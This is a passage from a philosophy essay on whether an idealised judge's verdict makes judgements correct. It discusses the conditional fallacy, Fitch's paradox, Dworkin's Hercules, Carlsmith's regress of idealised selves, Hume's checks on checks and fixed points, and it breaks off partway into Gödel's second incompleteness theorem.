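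### Idealising to stay out of trouble

Kauppinen finds a different reason for appealing to ideal judges in Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their first reactions get into trouble they want to avoid, such as quarrels, ill health and poor choices of decoration, so they learn to discount some reactions and rely on others. An impartial spectator helps people with competing aims to live together, and a good critic helps them find more pleasure and less boredom. This is more like a reason for adopting a useful procedure than a reason for keeping an instrument accurate.

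This view also explains why we need more than one kind of ideal judge. Kauppinen imagines a pop star called Lady Giga who dresses brilliantly and is mean to her assistants. An ideal critic would admire her and an impartial spectator wouldn't, and both would be right.

But a realist can ask what makes a perspective ideal. Kauppinen answers that it is the one that most reliably avoids the trouble that uncorrected reactions cause. The judge doesn't decide whether a perspective does this, so the realist can say that cruelty is wrong because of the trouble it causes, and that the judge is merely good at noticing this. Kauppinen could reply that we choose the judge by how reliably her perspective avoids trouble, but that her verdicts then determine what is right in each case. He would then have to accept her verdict even in an unusual case where following it made the trouble worse.

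In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) takes up an option that Enoch left open and suggests that we can revise our ideas about reasons, much as some philosophers would revise our ideas about colour. They think the science of vision gives us reason to abandon the common assumption that colours belong to objects whether or not anyone can see them, though we can still say truly that grass is green. Jurjako also doubts that ordinary people think of reasons as independent of minds, and cites studies of their moral opinions. When Yifan Sun objected that these studies don't favour either side, Jurjako answered that a neutral result was enough, because Enoch needs ordinary thought to favour mind-independent facts.

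Jurjako's own reason for idealising is that it allows people to be wrong about their reasons. Somebody who wants to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, has no good reason to drink it. This is true, but many idealisations would allow for some mistakes, so it doesn't tell us which to use. Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. He thinks subjectivists do need to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most of them suppose.

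So Enoch seems wrong to think that only a realist can justify idealising without revising ordinary thought. But his opponents need separate reasons for making the judge informed and impartial, and perhaps a third for making her calm, while a realist can give the same reason for every trait, that it makes her more likely to be right.

### When the judge changes the answer

Robert Shope described a different problem in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Philosophers often explain a statement in terms of what would happen if some condition held, and forget that the condition might change whether the statement is true. For example, if a chameleon turns green when someone switches on the light, the light changes whether "the chameleon is green" is true.

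Suppose Putnam has gone out and his study is empty. We can test his definition of truth on the statement "Nobody is in the study", assuming that the ideal conditions are the same as for his statement about the chair and so include being in the room.

1. The statement is true if and only if someone in ideal conditions would judge it to be true.
2. Someone in ideal conditions would be in the study.
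3. She would notice that she was there, and so would judge the statement to be false.
4. Therefore the statement is false, even though the study is empty.

We could let the judge look through the window instead, but then she would get the wrong answer about whether anybody was looking at the study.

The fallacy also affects theories of reasons. Robert Johnson gives the example of a man with the delusion that he is James Bond. The man has good reason to see a psychiatrist, but if he were fully rational he wouldn't have the delusion, so he would have no reason to see one. A theory on which he should do what his rational self would do in his place therefore gives the wrong answer.

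An adviser can avoid this mistake by considering the situation from outside. The man's rational self knows that the actual man is deluded, and wants him to get help. Firth's observer can also judge an act without being present when it happens. The conditional fallacy therefore damages theories that put the judge into the situation she is judging, but not those that let her consider the actual situation from outside.

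Relying on an adviser's wishes creates a new difficulty. Kauppinen imagines a case where your sincere admiration for Kim Jong-un would save a hundred dissidents. A kind adviser would want you to admire him, but that wouldn't make him admirable. Kauppinen's solution is that the adviser would approve of your *having* the attitude without endorsing what it moves people to do. Admiration, for example, moves people to imitate. For judgements such as "this objection refutes the argument", it seems simpler to ask what the adviser herself believes.

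If the judge only tracks the facts, none of this matters much. A cold thermometer slightly cools the tea it measures, but we can correct the reading because the tea had a temperature before we measured it.

### Plantinga's proof that ideal inquirers exist

In *How to Be an Anti-Realist* (1982), Alvin Plantinga considered the view that a statement is true if and only if ideally rational inquirers with all the relevant evidence would accept it. Most people who find this attractive think that there aren't any such inquirers. Plantinga argued that the view implies that there are. In outline:

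1. Suppose that there are no ideal inquirers. Then "There are no ideal inquirers" is true.
2. According to the definition, if there were ideal inquirers, they would accept this statement.
3. But ideal inquirers with all the evidence would know that they existed, so they wouldn't accept it.
4. The supposition must therefore be wrong, and ideal inquirers exist.

The definition is supposed to say what truth is, so it should hold in every possible situation. If it does, so does the argument, and ideal inquirers exist *necessarily*. Plantinga, a Christian, readily accepted that there is necessarily a perfect knower. He concluded that the sensible way to be an anti-realist is to be a theist, which is a stronger commitment than most anti-realists wanted.

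Firth's theory survives this argument because it covers only ethical judgements. "There are no ideal observers" isn't an ethical statement, so Firth doesn't have to say that an ideal observer would accept it. A theory of what makes jokes funny avoids the argument for the same reason. The argument threatens theories that cover every truth, including truths about whether the judges exist.

Wright's notion of superassertibility doesn't mention ideal inquirers, but as a theory of all truths it has a similar problem. The universe might never have contained any thinkers. In that case "There are never any thinkers" would have been true, but nobody could have had a lasting warrant for it, because anyone with a warrant is a thinker. This is a problem for Wright only if he claims that truth in every subject is superassertibility.

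### Fitch's proof about unknown truths

Theories that define truth by what good inquirers would accept usually imply that every truth is knowable. A short proof, which the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, shows that this modest-sounding claim has an absurd consequence. (Fitch got the idea from an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church.)

Suppose that one of the guests ate an odd number of peas at dinner, and that nobody counted or ever finds out. Let p be the statement that the number was odd, and let Kp mean that somebody at some time knows p. Then:

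1. *p and not-Kp* is true, because the number was odd and nobody ever knows it.
2. If every truth is knowable, it is possible for someone to know *p and not-Kp*.
3. Suppose somebody does know it. Then she knows the first half, so Kp is true.
4. People can know only what is true, so the second half, not-Kp, is also true.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody could know *p and not-Kp*. This contradicts step 2.

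The same argument works for any other unknown truth in place of p. So if every truth is knowable, each truth is known by someone at some time, including how many peas every guest has ever eaten.

Hoffmann's examples of truths that we could never establish were of things like the contents of a black hole. The number of peas is different, because anyone at the table could have counted them. But nobody could know the combined truth that the number was odd *and* nobody ever knows it, because learning that the number was odd would make the second part false.

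Superassertibility faces a version of the same problem, even though a warrant doesn't guarantee truth. A warrant for "p, and nobody ever has a warrant for p" would include a warrant for p. Anyone who had this warrant and reflected on having it would have good reason to reject the second half of the claim, so the warrant wouldn't survive scrutiny.

Neil Tennant responds by claiming only that a truth is knowable if knowing it wouldn't involve a contradiction. This blocks the proof, but it seems to exclude the counterexample just because it is one. Dorothy Edgington's response is more interesting because it resembles the move from imitation to advice. She suggests that someone in a different possible situation, in which people count peas, could know that in our situation the number of peas was odd and nobody found out. Timothy Williamson objects that it is hard to see how people in a merely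 possible situation could think about ours in particular, when so many others are like it.

Theories that cover only one subject can again answer the objection more easily. "This joke is funny and nobody ever realises it" combines a claim about comedy with a claim about history. Someone can hold that people could recognise every funny joke as funny without holding that they could know every truth about who has recognised what.

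### Wright's provisional conditionals

Wright's repair for the chameleon also helps with Putnam's study and Plantinga's proof. He calls the repaired statements provisional equations. Where C is a description of good conditions, they have this form:

*If C holds, then p is true if and only if the judge judges that p.*

If someone is in the study and looking around in good light, she will judge correctly that somebody is there, but nothing follows about the study when it is empty. Plantinga's argument no longer works either, because an equation that applies only to worlds with ideal inquirers doesn't settle what is true in a world without them.

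Such an equation can't define truth for cases in which C doesn't hold, so Wright uses it to test whether the best judgements in a subject determine the facts. We must be able to know that the equation is true just by thinking about the concepts involved. The conditions must be substantial and not circular, and whether they hold must not depend on the kind of fact that the judge is judging. There must also be no better explanation of why good judgements match the facts.

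Wright thinks colours do well on these tests but shapes don't. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, you have to look at it from several sides, so it mustn't change shape while you walk round it, and that condition is itself about shape. He thinks moral judgements fail for a similar reason, because who is fit to judge moral matters is partly a moral question.

A realist may still ask what makes a wall red when nobody is looking. A natural answer is that it has the same kind of surface as walls that look red in good light. But then the surface explains why good observers judge the wall to be red, which is roughly the realist's view. Wright could reply that this kind of surface counts as *red* only because of our reactions, so colour gives some support to both sides.

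### Kripke, Boghossian and 68 + 57

Wright's second and third tests raise the general problem of whether we can describe good conditions without saying what the correct answers are. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke finds this problem even in simple addition. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that until now she has used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the correct answer given what she meant.

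One reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to forget to carry the one, and nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. So we have to ask what she would say if she never slipped and had an enormous brain and an endless life. Kripke says we have no idea, since she might go mad with a brain that size. If we stipulate that the larger brain would give the answer that fits what she meant by "plus", we are assuming what we set out to explain.

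Paul Boghossian showed in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that the trouble also arises without enormous brains. Somebody looking at a horse from three metres away in good light will probably judge that it is a horse, but not if she believes that a film crew has filled the field with mechanical ones, or that she has taken a drug that makes cows look like horses. We can exclude each such belief, but endlessly many others could mislead her. If we exclude them all at once, by requiring that she has no beliefs that would lead her to misjudge horses, we have used the correct answers to pick the conditions.

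These arguments count most against theories that try to explain what thoughts and words *mean* by what people would say in ideal conditions. A theory of comedy can assume that the audience understands the words, but it still has to describe the audience. Jaffro sees nothing wrong with saying that a joke is funny if and only if suitable people find it funny, as long as we don't choose those people by their sense of the comic. It may be hard to avoid choosing them that way. An attentive, sober and fluent audience won't laugh if it thinks the comedian is confessing to a real crime. We can add that the audience must know he is joking, but, as with the horse, we may never finish the list of conditions.

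Jurjako accepts some of this. His account of reasons relies on a notion of rationality that he doesn't try to define in wholly non-normative terms, and he points out that biologists and cognitive scientists use such notions too. This is a reasonable position, but in taking it he gives up the hope of explaining everything about reasons in terms that don't already involve them.

A realist has less trouble choosing the conditions for ideal judgement, because he can pick those in which people tend to be right. But he must still explain what makes "plus" mean addition, so Kripke's sceptic is a problem for him too.

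### Hercules and the murderer's inheritance

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced a judge called Hercules in *Hard Cases* (1975). Hercules has superhuman skill, learning and patience, but he doesn't make law as he pleases. In Dworkin's later account, he looks for the principles that both fit a country's statutes and past decisions well enough and show them in their best moral light.

Dworkin discusses a real case that we can give to Hercules. In the 1880s, Elmer Palmer of New York poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will in Elmer's favour. The law on wills didn't mention murderers, and the will was otherwise valid. Hercules might notice that courts in other areas of law refuse to let people profit from their own wrongs. For example, they won't enforce a contract for someone who obtained it by fraud. Reading the law of wills to let Elmer inherit would put it at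 odds with these decisions and would also be morally worse. So Hercules rules against Elmer, as New York's highest court did in 1889.

If we asked Hercules why Elmer has no right to the money, he would cite the principle and the earlier cases, not his own coming ruling. If he thought his ruling would be correct simply because he made it, he would have no reason to read the cases. His reasons would also count against Elmer if Hercules didn't exist. He therefore appears to find the answer rather than create it, just as the gods in the *Euthyphro* seem to love what is already holy.

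A constitutive theorist can reply that Hercules needn't think about his own role. Someone who laughs at a joke is thinking about the joke, not about her sense of humour. Similarly, Hercules can attend to the cases, while the theorist maintains that the answer is correct because anyone who reasoned like him would reach it. But the theorist then has to explain what it is for a precedent to count against Elmer. If it counts against him whatever any judge would think, the realist is right. If it counts only because it would move a judge like Hercules, the theorist has to explain why the standard should be a judge whom it moves.

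Actual courts are a confusing model here because their verdicts both state what the law requires and settle the case. Once the New York court had ruled, Elmer couldn't collect the money, even if the court had misread the law. H. L. A. Hart explained this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by distinguishing a *final* decision from an *infallible* one. A scorer's ruling settles the score for practical purposes, but the scorer can still make mistakes, because he is supposed to apply the scoring rule. If the score were simply whatever he said, he couldn't make any. Hercules applies the law as the scorer applies the scoring rule, but because he never makes mistakes, it is easy to think that the law is simply whatever he says.

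The facts that Hercules finds depend partly on minds, because legislators passed the statutes and judges decided the earlier cases. A realist about law can accept this and claim only that the correct answer doesn't depend on the verdict of the judge now looking for it.

### What are the facts, and how could anyone know them?

A realist has to say what the ideal judge tracks. This is fairly easy for part of the speed camera case. Suppose the junction has always averaged four accidents a year, and the council chose it for a camera after a year with nine. The best forecast for the next year is about four, so we should expect about five fewer accidents even without a camera. A judge can work this out, but she doesn't make it true. It is harder to find a fact that makes the objection strong enough to count as a refutation. The realist could say that the figures support the council's claim to a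 certain degree, and that "refutes" is only a vague word for a large loss of support. He would then have to explain what makes that degree of support the right one, since reasoners can weigh the same evidence differently.

Tracking is harder to explain when the facts are about value. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch defends the view that there are normative facts over and above all the natural ones. He doesn't think these facts cause anything, which makes his comparison with the watch awkward. A watchmaker can explain how a charged battery helps the hands keep time, but Enoch needs to explain how being calm and well informed helps anyone's opinions match facts that have no effects.

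Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution makes the match between our beliefs about value and independent facts about value look like a coincidence. People probably value their children and fear pain because these attitudes helped their ancestors to reproduce, and they would have helped whether or not they were correct. Enoch answers that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution favoured attitudes that promote survival, so the attitudes it gave us tend to promote something good. This would explain the match, but it relies on a belief about what is good to show that our beliefs about what is good are reliable. Enoch might reply that we likewise have to rely on our eyes to check our eyesight, but we can also explain how light carries information from the object to the eye.

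Jurjako finds it puzzling that timeless facts about reasons should suit our changing lives so well. In Sun's example, a son has a reason to call his mother when she is expecting a call but not when she is taking a nap. A realist can say that, necessarily, anyone in that situation has that reason. Jurjako asks what makes the situation produce a reason, and suspects that the answer involves the son's caring about his mother. If she had treated him terribly, he might have no reason to call. The realist can add her past behaviour to the description of the situation, but must still explain why the necessary truths match what people care about so closely.

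Enoch's main argument for believing in such facts is that we need them when we seriously try to decide what to do, much as scientists need electrons to explain their results. An obvious objection is that deciding may require only the *belief* that there is a right answer. Lenman (2014), among others, has challenged Enoch's argument, in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*.

Realism is least attractive in comedy, because realists probably can't say what is funny without looking at what amuses people. They could say that a joke is funny if it violates expectations harmlessly, which it can do before anyone laughs. But a misprint in a bus timetable can also violate expectations harmlessly without being funny, so they would still have to say which violations are funny. If they claim instead that funniness has nothing to do with anyone's amusement, then everyone might have been wrong about every joke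 ever told, and the funniest thing in the world might be something that amuses nobody.

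## The objection that every reasoner has a better successor

If an idealised judge's verdict is what *makes* a judgement correct, and there is always a better judge, it is unclear whose verdict counts. Realists don't face this problem, because they think the facts make a judgement correct, independently of any judge's verdict.

### The argument in five steps

Let R be the reasoner whose verdicts set the standard. The successor regress runs as follows:

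1. A judgement is correct if and only if R would make it.
2. Every reasoner has a successor, who has better information, more time, a better method or better self-checking.
3. A successor may disagree with the reasoner she improves on.
4. If R's successor disagrees with R, R's verdict isn't final, because whatever made R a better judge than an ordinary person makes the successor a better judge than R.
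5. So R isn't the standard, and since R could be any reasoner, no reasoner is.

Suppose R spends a year studying accident figures from 50 junctions and decides that the critic's objection refutes the council's argument about the speed camera. Someone else spends two years on figures from 100 junctions and decides that it doesn't. We preferred R to a busy councillor because she had more time and more figures, so it would be odd to insist that R is right when the second person had more of both.

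The argument has a gap because step 3 is only the claim that a successor *may* disagree, not that one would. (Wright relied on the same distinction when he told Pettit that possible defeat isn't actual defeat.) If nobody better than R would in fact disagree with her about the junction, she is right about it, but apparently because her verdict would survive any improvement in the reasoner rather than because it is hers.

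Firth accepts step 1 for moral judgements and rejects step 2. His observer knows every non-ethical fact, so nobody could be better informed. *Ideal reasoners don't believe in zombies* (2017) quotes a similar definition from Peter Menzies for judgements about what is possible. Menzies calls someone an ideal conceiver if she has none of the cognitive limitations that lead us to discount people's opinions on the subject. Definitions like these work only if the qualities that make someone a better judge have a maximum. Hume's critics are a harder case because, even if a critic can be completely free of prejudice, she can always get more practice.

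Epistemologists who use an ideal reasoner to study rational belief can accept step 2 for information but reject it for reasoning. In the museum case, a reasoner who has seen the film knows more than one who has only the hair, but she doesn't overrule the other reasoner, because each responded perfectly to the evidence she had.

Wright can accept steps 2 and 3, but he rejects step 1 because his definition doesn't pick out any particular reasoner. Realists reject step 1 too.

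### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He reaches a version of the regress by asking how we should choose the idealisation procedure.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. He can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he warns that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. If Galaxy Joe's opinion determines what is valuable for Carlsmith, we need to know whether the procedure that produced Galaxy Joe was the right one.

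We could try to describe the right procedure without mentioning the person's own attitudes. Carlsmith thinks the best candidate is giving the person full information. This clearly helps Alfred, who wants to make his puppy happy and doesn't know it is a robot without feelings. It does less for Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. She could know every fact about herself and the colleague and still have both desires.

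Philosophers therefore tend to add further improvements, such as a calm mood or freedom from bias, and then have to answer Enoch's question of why these are improvements. They might borrow standards from subjects that do have right answers. Scientists like simple theories, for example, perhaps because the truth in science is often simple. But Carlsmith asks why that should make simplicity a virtue in a subject with no independent truth for simple theories to match.

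The next option is to let people's actual attitudes determine the procedure. Harriet wishes she had no cruel desires, so her improved self has none. But that wish is itself just a desire, and it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should override other desires. Harriet may also be torn about how to improve herself. Telling her to settle this in the best way is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by a vote under the best system. And if her present preferences determine the procedure, she can't be mistaken about it, even if she would happily stare at a pattern of pixels that reprogrammed her brain.

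Tanyi (2017), in *Norm-expressivism and regress*, finds a related difficulty in Allan Gibbard's theory of reasons, which justifies a norm by appealing to a higher norm that tells everyone to follow it. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, volunteers obeyed orders to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks, although they thought this was wrong. Suppose their upbringing had also given them a higher norm of accepting whatever society asked of them. They could have dismissed that norm as indoctrination, so it too would have needed a justification.

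Carlsmith's remaining option is to let Harriet's *idealised* attitudes choose the procedure, on the grounds that she wouldn't choose the pixels if she were wiser. But we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. We could instead require only that people who have been through the procedure are glad they chose it. Carlsmith objects that this is much too easy to satisfy. If I brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you would probably be grateful, because you would believe I had shown you what really matters.

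We could instead have someone check each step. Suppose what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, and another ten copies must spend a thousand years approving every step. Carlsmith asks why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. He says this feels like a game of naming the largest number, which nobody can win because the next player can always add one. He pictures an endless army of ghostly copies of himself who can't move until their supervisors arrive, while the supervisors wait for supervisors of their own.

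Carlsmith's difficulty arises because the result of the idealised process is meant to *constitute* the truth about what is valuable for him. If a longer process would have corrected that result, the shorter one apparently wasn't ideal. Ten copies of him with a thousand years each would still be a vast improvement on the way anyone makes decisions now, but he isn't just asking how to think when time is short or how to find an adviser better than his present self.

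### Three endless series

An endless series can be harmless. Every whole number has a larger successor, for example, and this causes no trouble for arithmetic. Gratton (1997), in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?*, calls a regress vicious if it implies something false. His main example comes from Gilbert Ryle, who attacked the theory that every intelligent act follows from intelligent planning. Since planning is itself an intelligent act, the theory implies that you would have to finish infinitely many acts before you could do anything intelligent. People do act intelligently, so the theory is false.

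Gratton points out that "every teacher is taught by a teacher" doesn't require infinitely many teachers, because two people could have taught each other. We get a regress only if every teacher needs a *new* teacher. Similarly, if reasoners only needed someone to check their work, two colleagues could check each other's. Step 2 of the successor regress is stronger, because two people can't each be better than the other.

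We can now imagine three endless series of reasoners, each better than the one before, who are considering whether the critic's objection refutes the council's argument:

*No, no, no, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, ...*

*Yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, ...*

*0.700, 0.750, 0.767, 0.775, 0.780, ...*

In the series where the first four reasoners answer no, the fifth notices something they missed and answers yes, and everyone after her agrees. The series has no best reasoner, but if "correct" means "undefeated", the correct answer is clearly yes, because none of the fifth reasoner's infinitely many successors overrules her.

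In the alternating series, each reasoner overturns the verdict of the one before, so neither yes nor no is undefeated. Here the regress does leave us without a correct answer. Pollock's endless chain of arguments, each defeating the one before, could produce such a series. We could accept that some questions have no correct answer, though this is easier to believe about whether a borderline joke is funny than about whether a number is prime. We might also suspect that the reasoners aren't getting better. But a constitutive theorist can't support this suspicion by saying that half of them must be wrong, because on this view there is no correct answer apart from what better reasoners conclude.

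The numbers in the remaining series are credences that the objection succeeds. The nth reasoner has this credence:

*0.8 − 0.1/n*

The credences get closer to 0.8 but never reach it. Mathematicians call 0.8 the limit of the series because, however small a distance you choose, every credence from some point onwards is within that distance of 0.8. For example, every reasoner after the tenth has a credence between 0.79 and 0.8. We can therefore define the correct credence as 0.8, even though no reasoner in the series has it.

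The answer can depend on whether we take the limit of the reasoners' verdicts or of their credences. Suppose their credences that the objection succeeds approach 0.8 but always stay below it. Suppose also that each reasoner says that the objection succeeds if her credence is at least 0.8, and otherwise says that it fails. Every reasoner will then say that it fails, so the limit of their verdicts is that it fails. But the limit of their credences is 0.8, which is high enough for a reasoner to say that it succeeds.

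Different questions can also settle at different points. Imagine that the nth reasoner looks for factors of a number by trying every smaller whole number from 2 up to n, and calls the number prime if she finds none. Reasoner 82 calls 8,051 prime. Reasoner 83 discovers that 83 divides it, and all her successors agree. Every number eventually gets a correct verdict that never changes again, but no reasoner is right about every number. Reasoner 100, for instance, is wrong about 10,403, which is 101 times 103. So the conclusion of the successor regress can be true, in that no single reasoner is the standard, while every question still has a correct answer. (Logicians have proved that some far more sophisticated kinds of reasoner have no best member either.)

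Like Pollock's machine, these reasoners can't tell from the verdicts so far whether a later verdict will differ. This is a serious problem for finding the correct answer, but a correct answer can still exist.

### Hume's checks on checks

An older regress concerns a single thinker who checks her own work. Hume observed in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the rules of mathematics are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. So after doing a calculation, we should consider how often our calculations have been right. But we could be wrong about that too, so we should also consider how good we are at estimating our own reliability, and so on for ever. Hume thought that each new doubt must weaken our original belief until nothing was left of it. He admitted that nobody can give up all their beliefs in this way, and said that human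 nature prevents it.

David Stove, quoted in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, called the argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". But Millican reports in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that it has had many defenders since the 1980s.

One of Thomas Reid's two objections, made in 1785, is that endless reductions in confidence can add up to a finite amount. If your confidence starts at 95% and falls by 5 percentage points, then by 2.5, then by 1.25, and so on, it never drops below 85%. Robert Fogelin answers that Hume needs only a minimum chance of error at each stage. If every doubt removes at least 1% of the remaining confidence, a hundred doubts will remove at least 63% of it, and enough doubts will remove practically all of it.

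Reid also objects that checking your work and finding it sound should make you *more* confident. A check may be like an extra witness. When independent witnesses report the same event, each additional report usually makes it more likely that the event happened. Hume may instead have been thinking of a message passed down a line, where each extra person is another chance for error.

Millican's more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige us to keep moving up a level. Suppose you have to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if you get it wrong. If someone offers to insure you against a mistake, you have good reason to look at your past record. If you find that you have solved 95% of such equations correctly, you should be willing to pay up to $50 for the insurance.

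You might then worry that the 95% figure is wrong. The sensible response is to count your past successes again, not to investigate how good you are at counting them. Such an investigation could help if you had the right records. If your estimates of your own accuracy had always been 3 percentage points too high, you should lower 95% to 92% and pay up to $80. But this would give you no reason to change your answer to the equation. At the next level up, you would almost certainly have no records, so you would be guessing.

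Millican adds that people tend to be worse at abstract reflection on their own abilities than at the problems they have trained to solve. A chess player who broods on her past endgames may play her current one worse. Hume wanted us to judge a method by its record, and if we doubted endlessly, we would abandon calculations that are right more than nine times out of ten. Hume left the argument out of his later *Enquiry* (1748), and Millican suspects that he noticed the problem when he tried to think of examples.

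This seems a good reply to Hume, but it answers only part of the successor regress. Carlsmith can agree that real people should stop checking when they run out of useful information, but he wants to know what makes an answer correct. Another layer of checkers might disagree with us even if we have no use for them.

Millican's reply does weaken step 2, though, because another layer of checking isn't automatically an improvement. Gratton discusses a similar case from William Poundstone. A map half as wide as the United States would be so big that it would have to appear on itself, and the map on the map would have to contain a map too. Each stage depends on the latest map being a significant geographical feature. A map that stretches from San Francisco to Kansas City is one, but if every map is half as wide as the one before, the thirtieth is only about four millimetres wide. Likewise, more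 checking may improve a reasoner for the first few rounds and then stop helping.

### Why humble reasoners need some self-trust

A related argument holds that a reasoner who must allow for every possible mistake before reaching a conclusion will never reach one. This doesn't depend on Hume's claim that confidence must shrink to nothing. Suppose a nurse works out a dose and knows that she sometimes makes mistakes. It seems humble to lower her confidence in the answer a little. But working out how much to lower it takes more reasoning, in which she could also make a mistake, so she should allow for that as well. Her confidence might hardly change after the first adjustment, but she would always have another possible mistake to allow for.

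She can't avoid this by making a single allowance for error in advance. She may know that she gets one calculation in 200 wrong, but she can't know beforehand that somebody will interrupt her halfway through this one. Once that happens, she has to do more reasoning to allow for it.

Some epistemologists conclude that we may accept the result of our reasoning when it is reasonable to think the reasoning was good enough, and ignore the small chance of error that remains. They think humility can't require us to allow for every possible mistake. How good the reasoning must be depends on what is at stake, so the nurse should check a dose more carefully than her share of a restaurant bill. On this view, humble people need some trust in their own reasoning, because someone who never stops checking hasn't accepted that she can't finish an endless task.

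We could also keep the stricter requirement as an ideal. A mind without our limits might make the right adjustment in one obvious step, as easily as we see that if it is raining and cold, then it is raining. People could then get close to the ideal with one or two adjustments, because later ones usually make very little difference. But their conclusions would never be fully justified, which is a serious drawback if we want to explain how a nurse can be justified in believing that she has the right dose.

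Doubting yourself can also lead you to doubt the rule that requires self-doubt. Suppose you believe that people should become less confident when equally good thinkers disagree with them, and then find that equally good thinkers disagree with you about this. Christensen (2026) reports in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that some philosophers think you can rationally lose confidence in the rule while still following it. Many others deny that this could be rational, because you would be following a rule you doubted.

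These arguments establish when a thinker may stop reasoning, but they don't guarantee that her conclusion is correct, so they don't supply a constitutive standard. The nurse, for example, can be fully justified in accepting a dose that one more check would have corrected.

### Can the regress be stopped?

We could choose a stopping point, such as ten copies and a thousand years. This would often give us a definite answer, but we would have to call it correct even if the copies would have found it mistaken a year later. If we had stopped at the reasoner who tries factors up to 82, 8,051 would count as prime. A realist can justify a stopping point here, because anyone who has tried every number up to 89 can settle whether 8,051 is prime. But this justification relies on a fact about factors, not on the reasoner's authority.

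A stopping point is easier to defend in comedy. People tell jokes to amuse other people, and Galaxy Joe might be too clever to find any of them funny. That wouldn't make him a better judge of jokes than an alert and sober dinner guest, so a theorist of comedy can deny that more intelligence always makes a better judge.

Taking the limit avoids an arbitrary stopping point. It works for the series that changes once and for the one that approaches 0.8, but not for the one that alternates. We also have to choose which series to use, because a reasoner could read more, think for longer, or learn the same facts in a different order, and these might lead to different limits. Carlsmith considers the hope that most reasonable procedures would reach roughly the same result, and remarks that this would be convenient. He also suggests that we could tolerate some disagreement. Even if his idealised selves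 had different ideals, hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he could still be sure that eating bricks was a mistake.

Wright requires a judgement to remain undefeated under every kind of improvement, so we don't have to choose one series. In a single series of yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the same result as taking the limit, because the series has a limit only if the verdict eventually stops changing. But a verdict can settle along one route of improvement without surviving all the others, as with the endless pile of cards.

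This seems the best reply for someone who thinks that better reasoning determines what is correct, because it allows every reasoner to have a successor. But some questions may have no correct answer. We still need to say what counts as better reasoning, and on questions of value this brings back Carlsmith's problem of how to choose the improvements.

A different approach is to look for a fixed point, which is a verdict that further reflection leaves unchanged. If f(v) is the verdict you would reach by starting with v and reflecting once more, v is a fixed point when:

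*f(v) = v*

Paul Christiano has used a fixed-point definition for judging answers that have no answer key. But an operation can have several fixed points, which it leaves unchanged, or none. Squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, whereas adding one changes every number. Reflection could be like either operation. Someone brainwashed into caring about paperclips may well be at a fixed point, because the more she reflects on paperclips, the more she wants them. So a verdict can be stable under reflection even if the rest of us have no reason to accept it.

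A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay suggested improving yourself in small steps, where each version of you has to approve the next. This would probably exclude the brainwashing, because you wouldn't approve of it now. Carlsmith agreed it would be reasonable to trust such a process more than his present self. But many small steps can take you somewhere you would have refused to go in one large step, and it isn't clear whether the refusal or the series of approvals should count for more. The reader thought the idea was a useful rule of thumb but didn't work as a definition of what is good.

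Even a final judge could not use the standard to decide what to do. Suppose that you should do whatever you would do if you knew everything, and that you now know everything. If you ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose without trying to match a further standard.

Carlsmith therefore suggests that we stop looking for a judge with final authority, and choose which advisers to trust and how far. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can visit any place or time and never gets tired, but who isn't much cleverer than he is. He would take this ghost's advice seriously, partly because he understands what sort of adviser it is. If the ghost founded a civilisation, he would trust that too at first, but less as its members became harder to understand. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might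 resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self.

This doesn't give people a shared standard of correctness, though it is appealing as advice about how to live. Suppose the critic and a councillor trust different advisers, who disagree about whether the objection refutes the council's argument. If correctness depends only on which adviser each person chooses, neither of them can be wrong. That would be absurd in arithmetic, where someone who chose to trust the reasoner who stops at 82 would still be wrong about 8,051.

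## Proofs that some kinds of reasoner have no best member

The premise that every reasoner has a better successor is only a plausible guess about people, but it is a theorem about two kinds of mechanical reasoner. One kind proves claims about numbers from a list of axioms, and the other predicts the next item in a sequence.

### Gödel's second theorem

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. We can treat it as a reasoner that accepts whatever follows from the axioms, and a computer with enough time could print everything the reasoner accepts. A theory like this is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, from it.

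Kurt Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For example, "no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in 0 = 1" becomes the claim that no whole number has a certain complicated property. We can then ask whether Peano arithmetic proves this claim. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that it doesn't, if it is consistent. The same is true of any consistent theory T that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. In outline:

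1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true if and only if T doesn't prove G.
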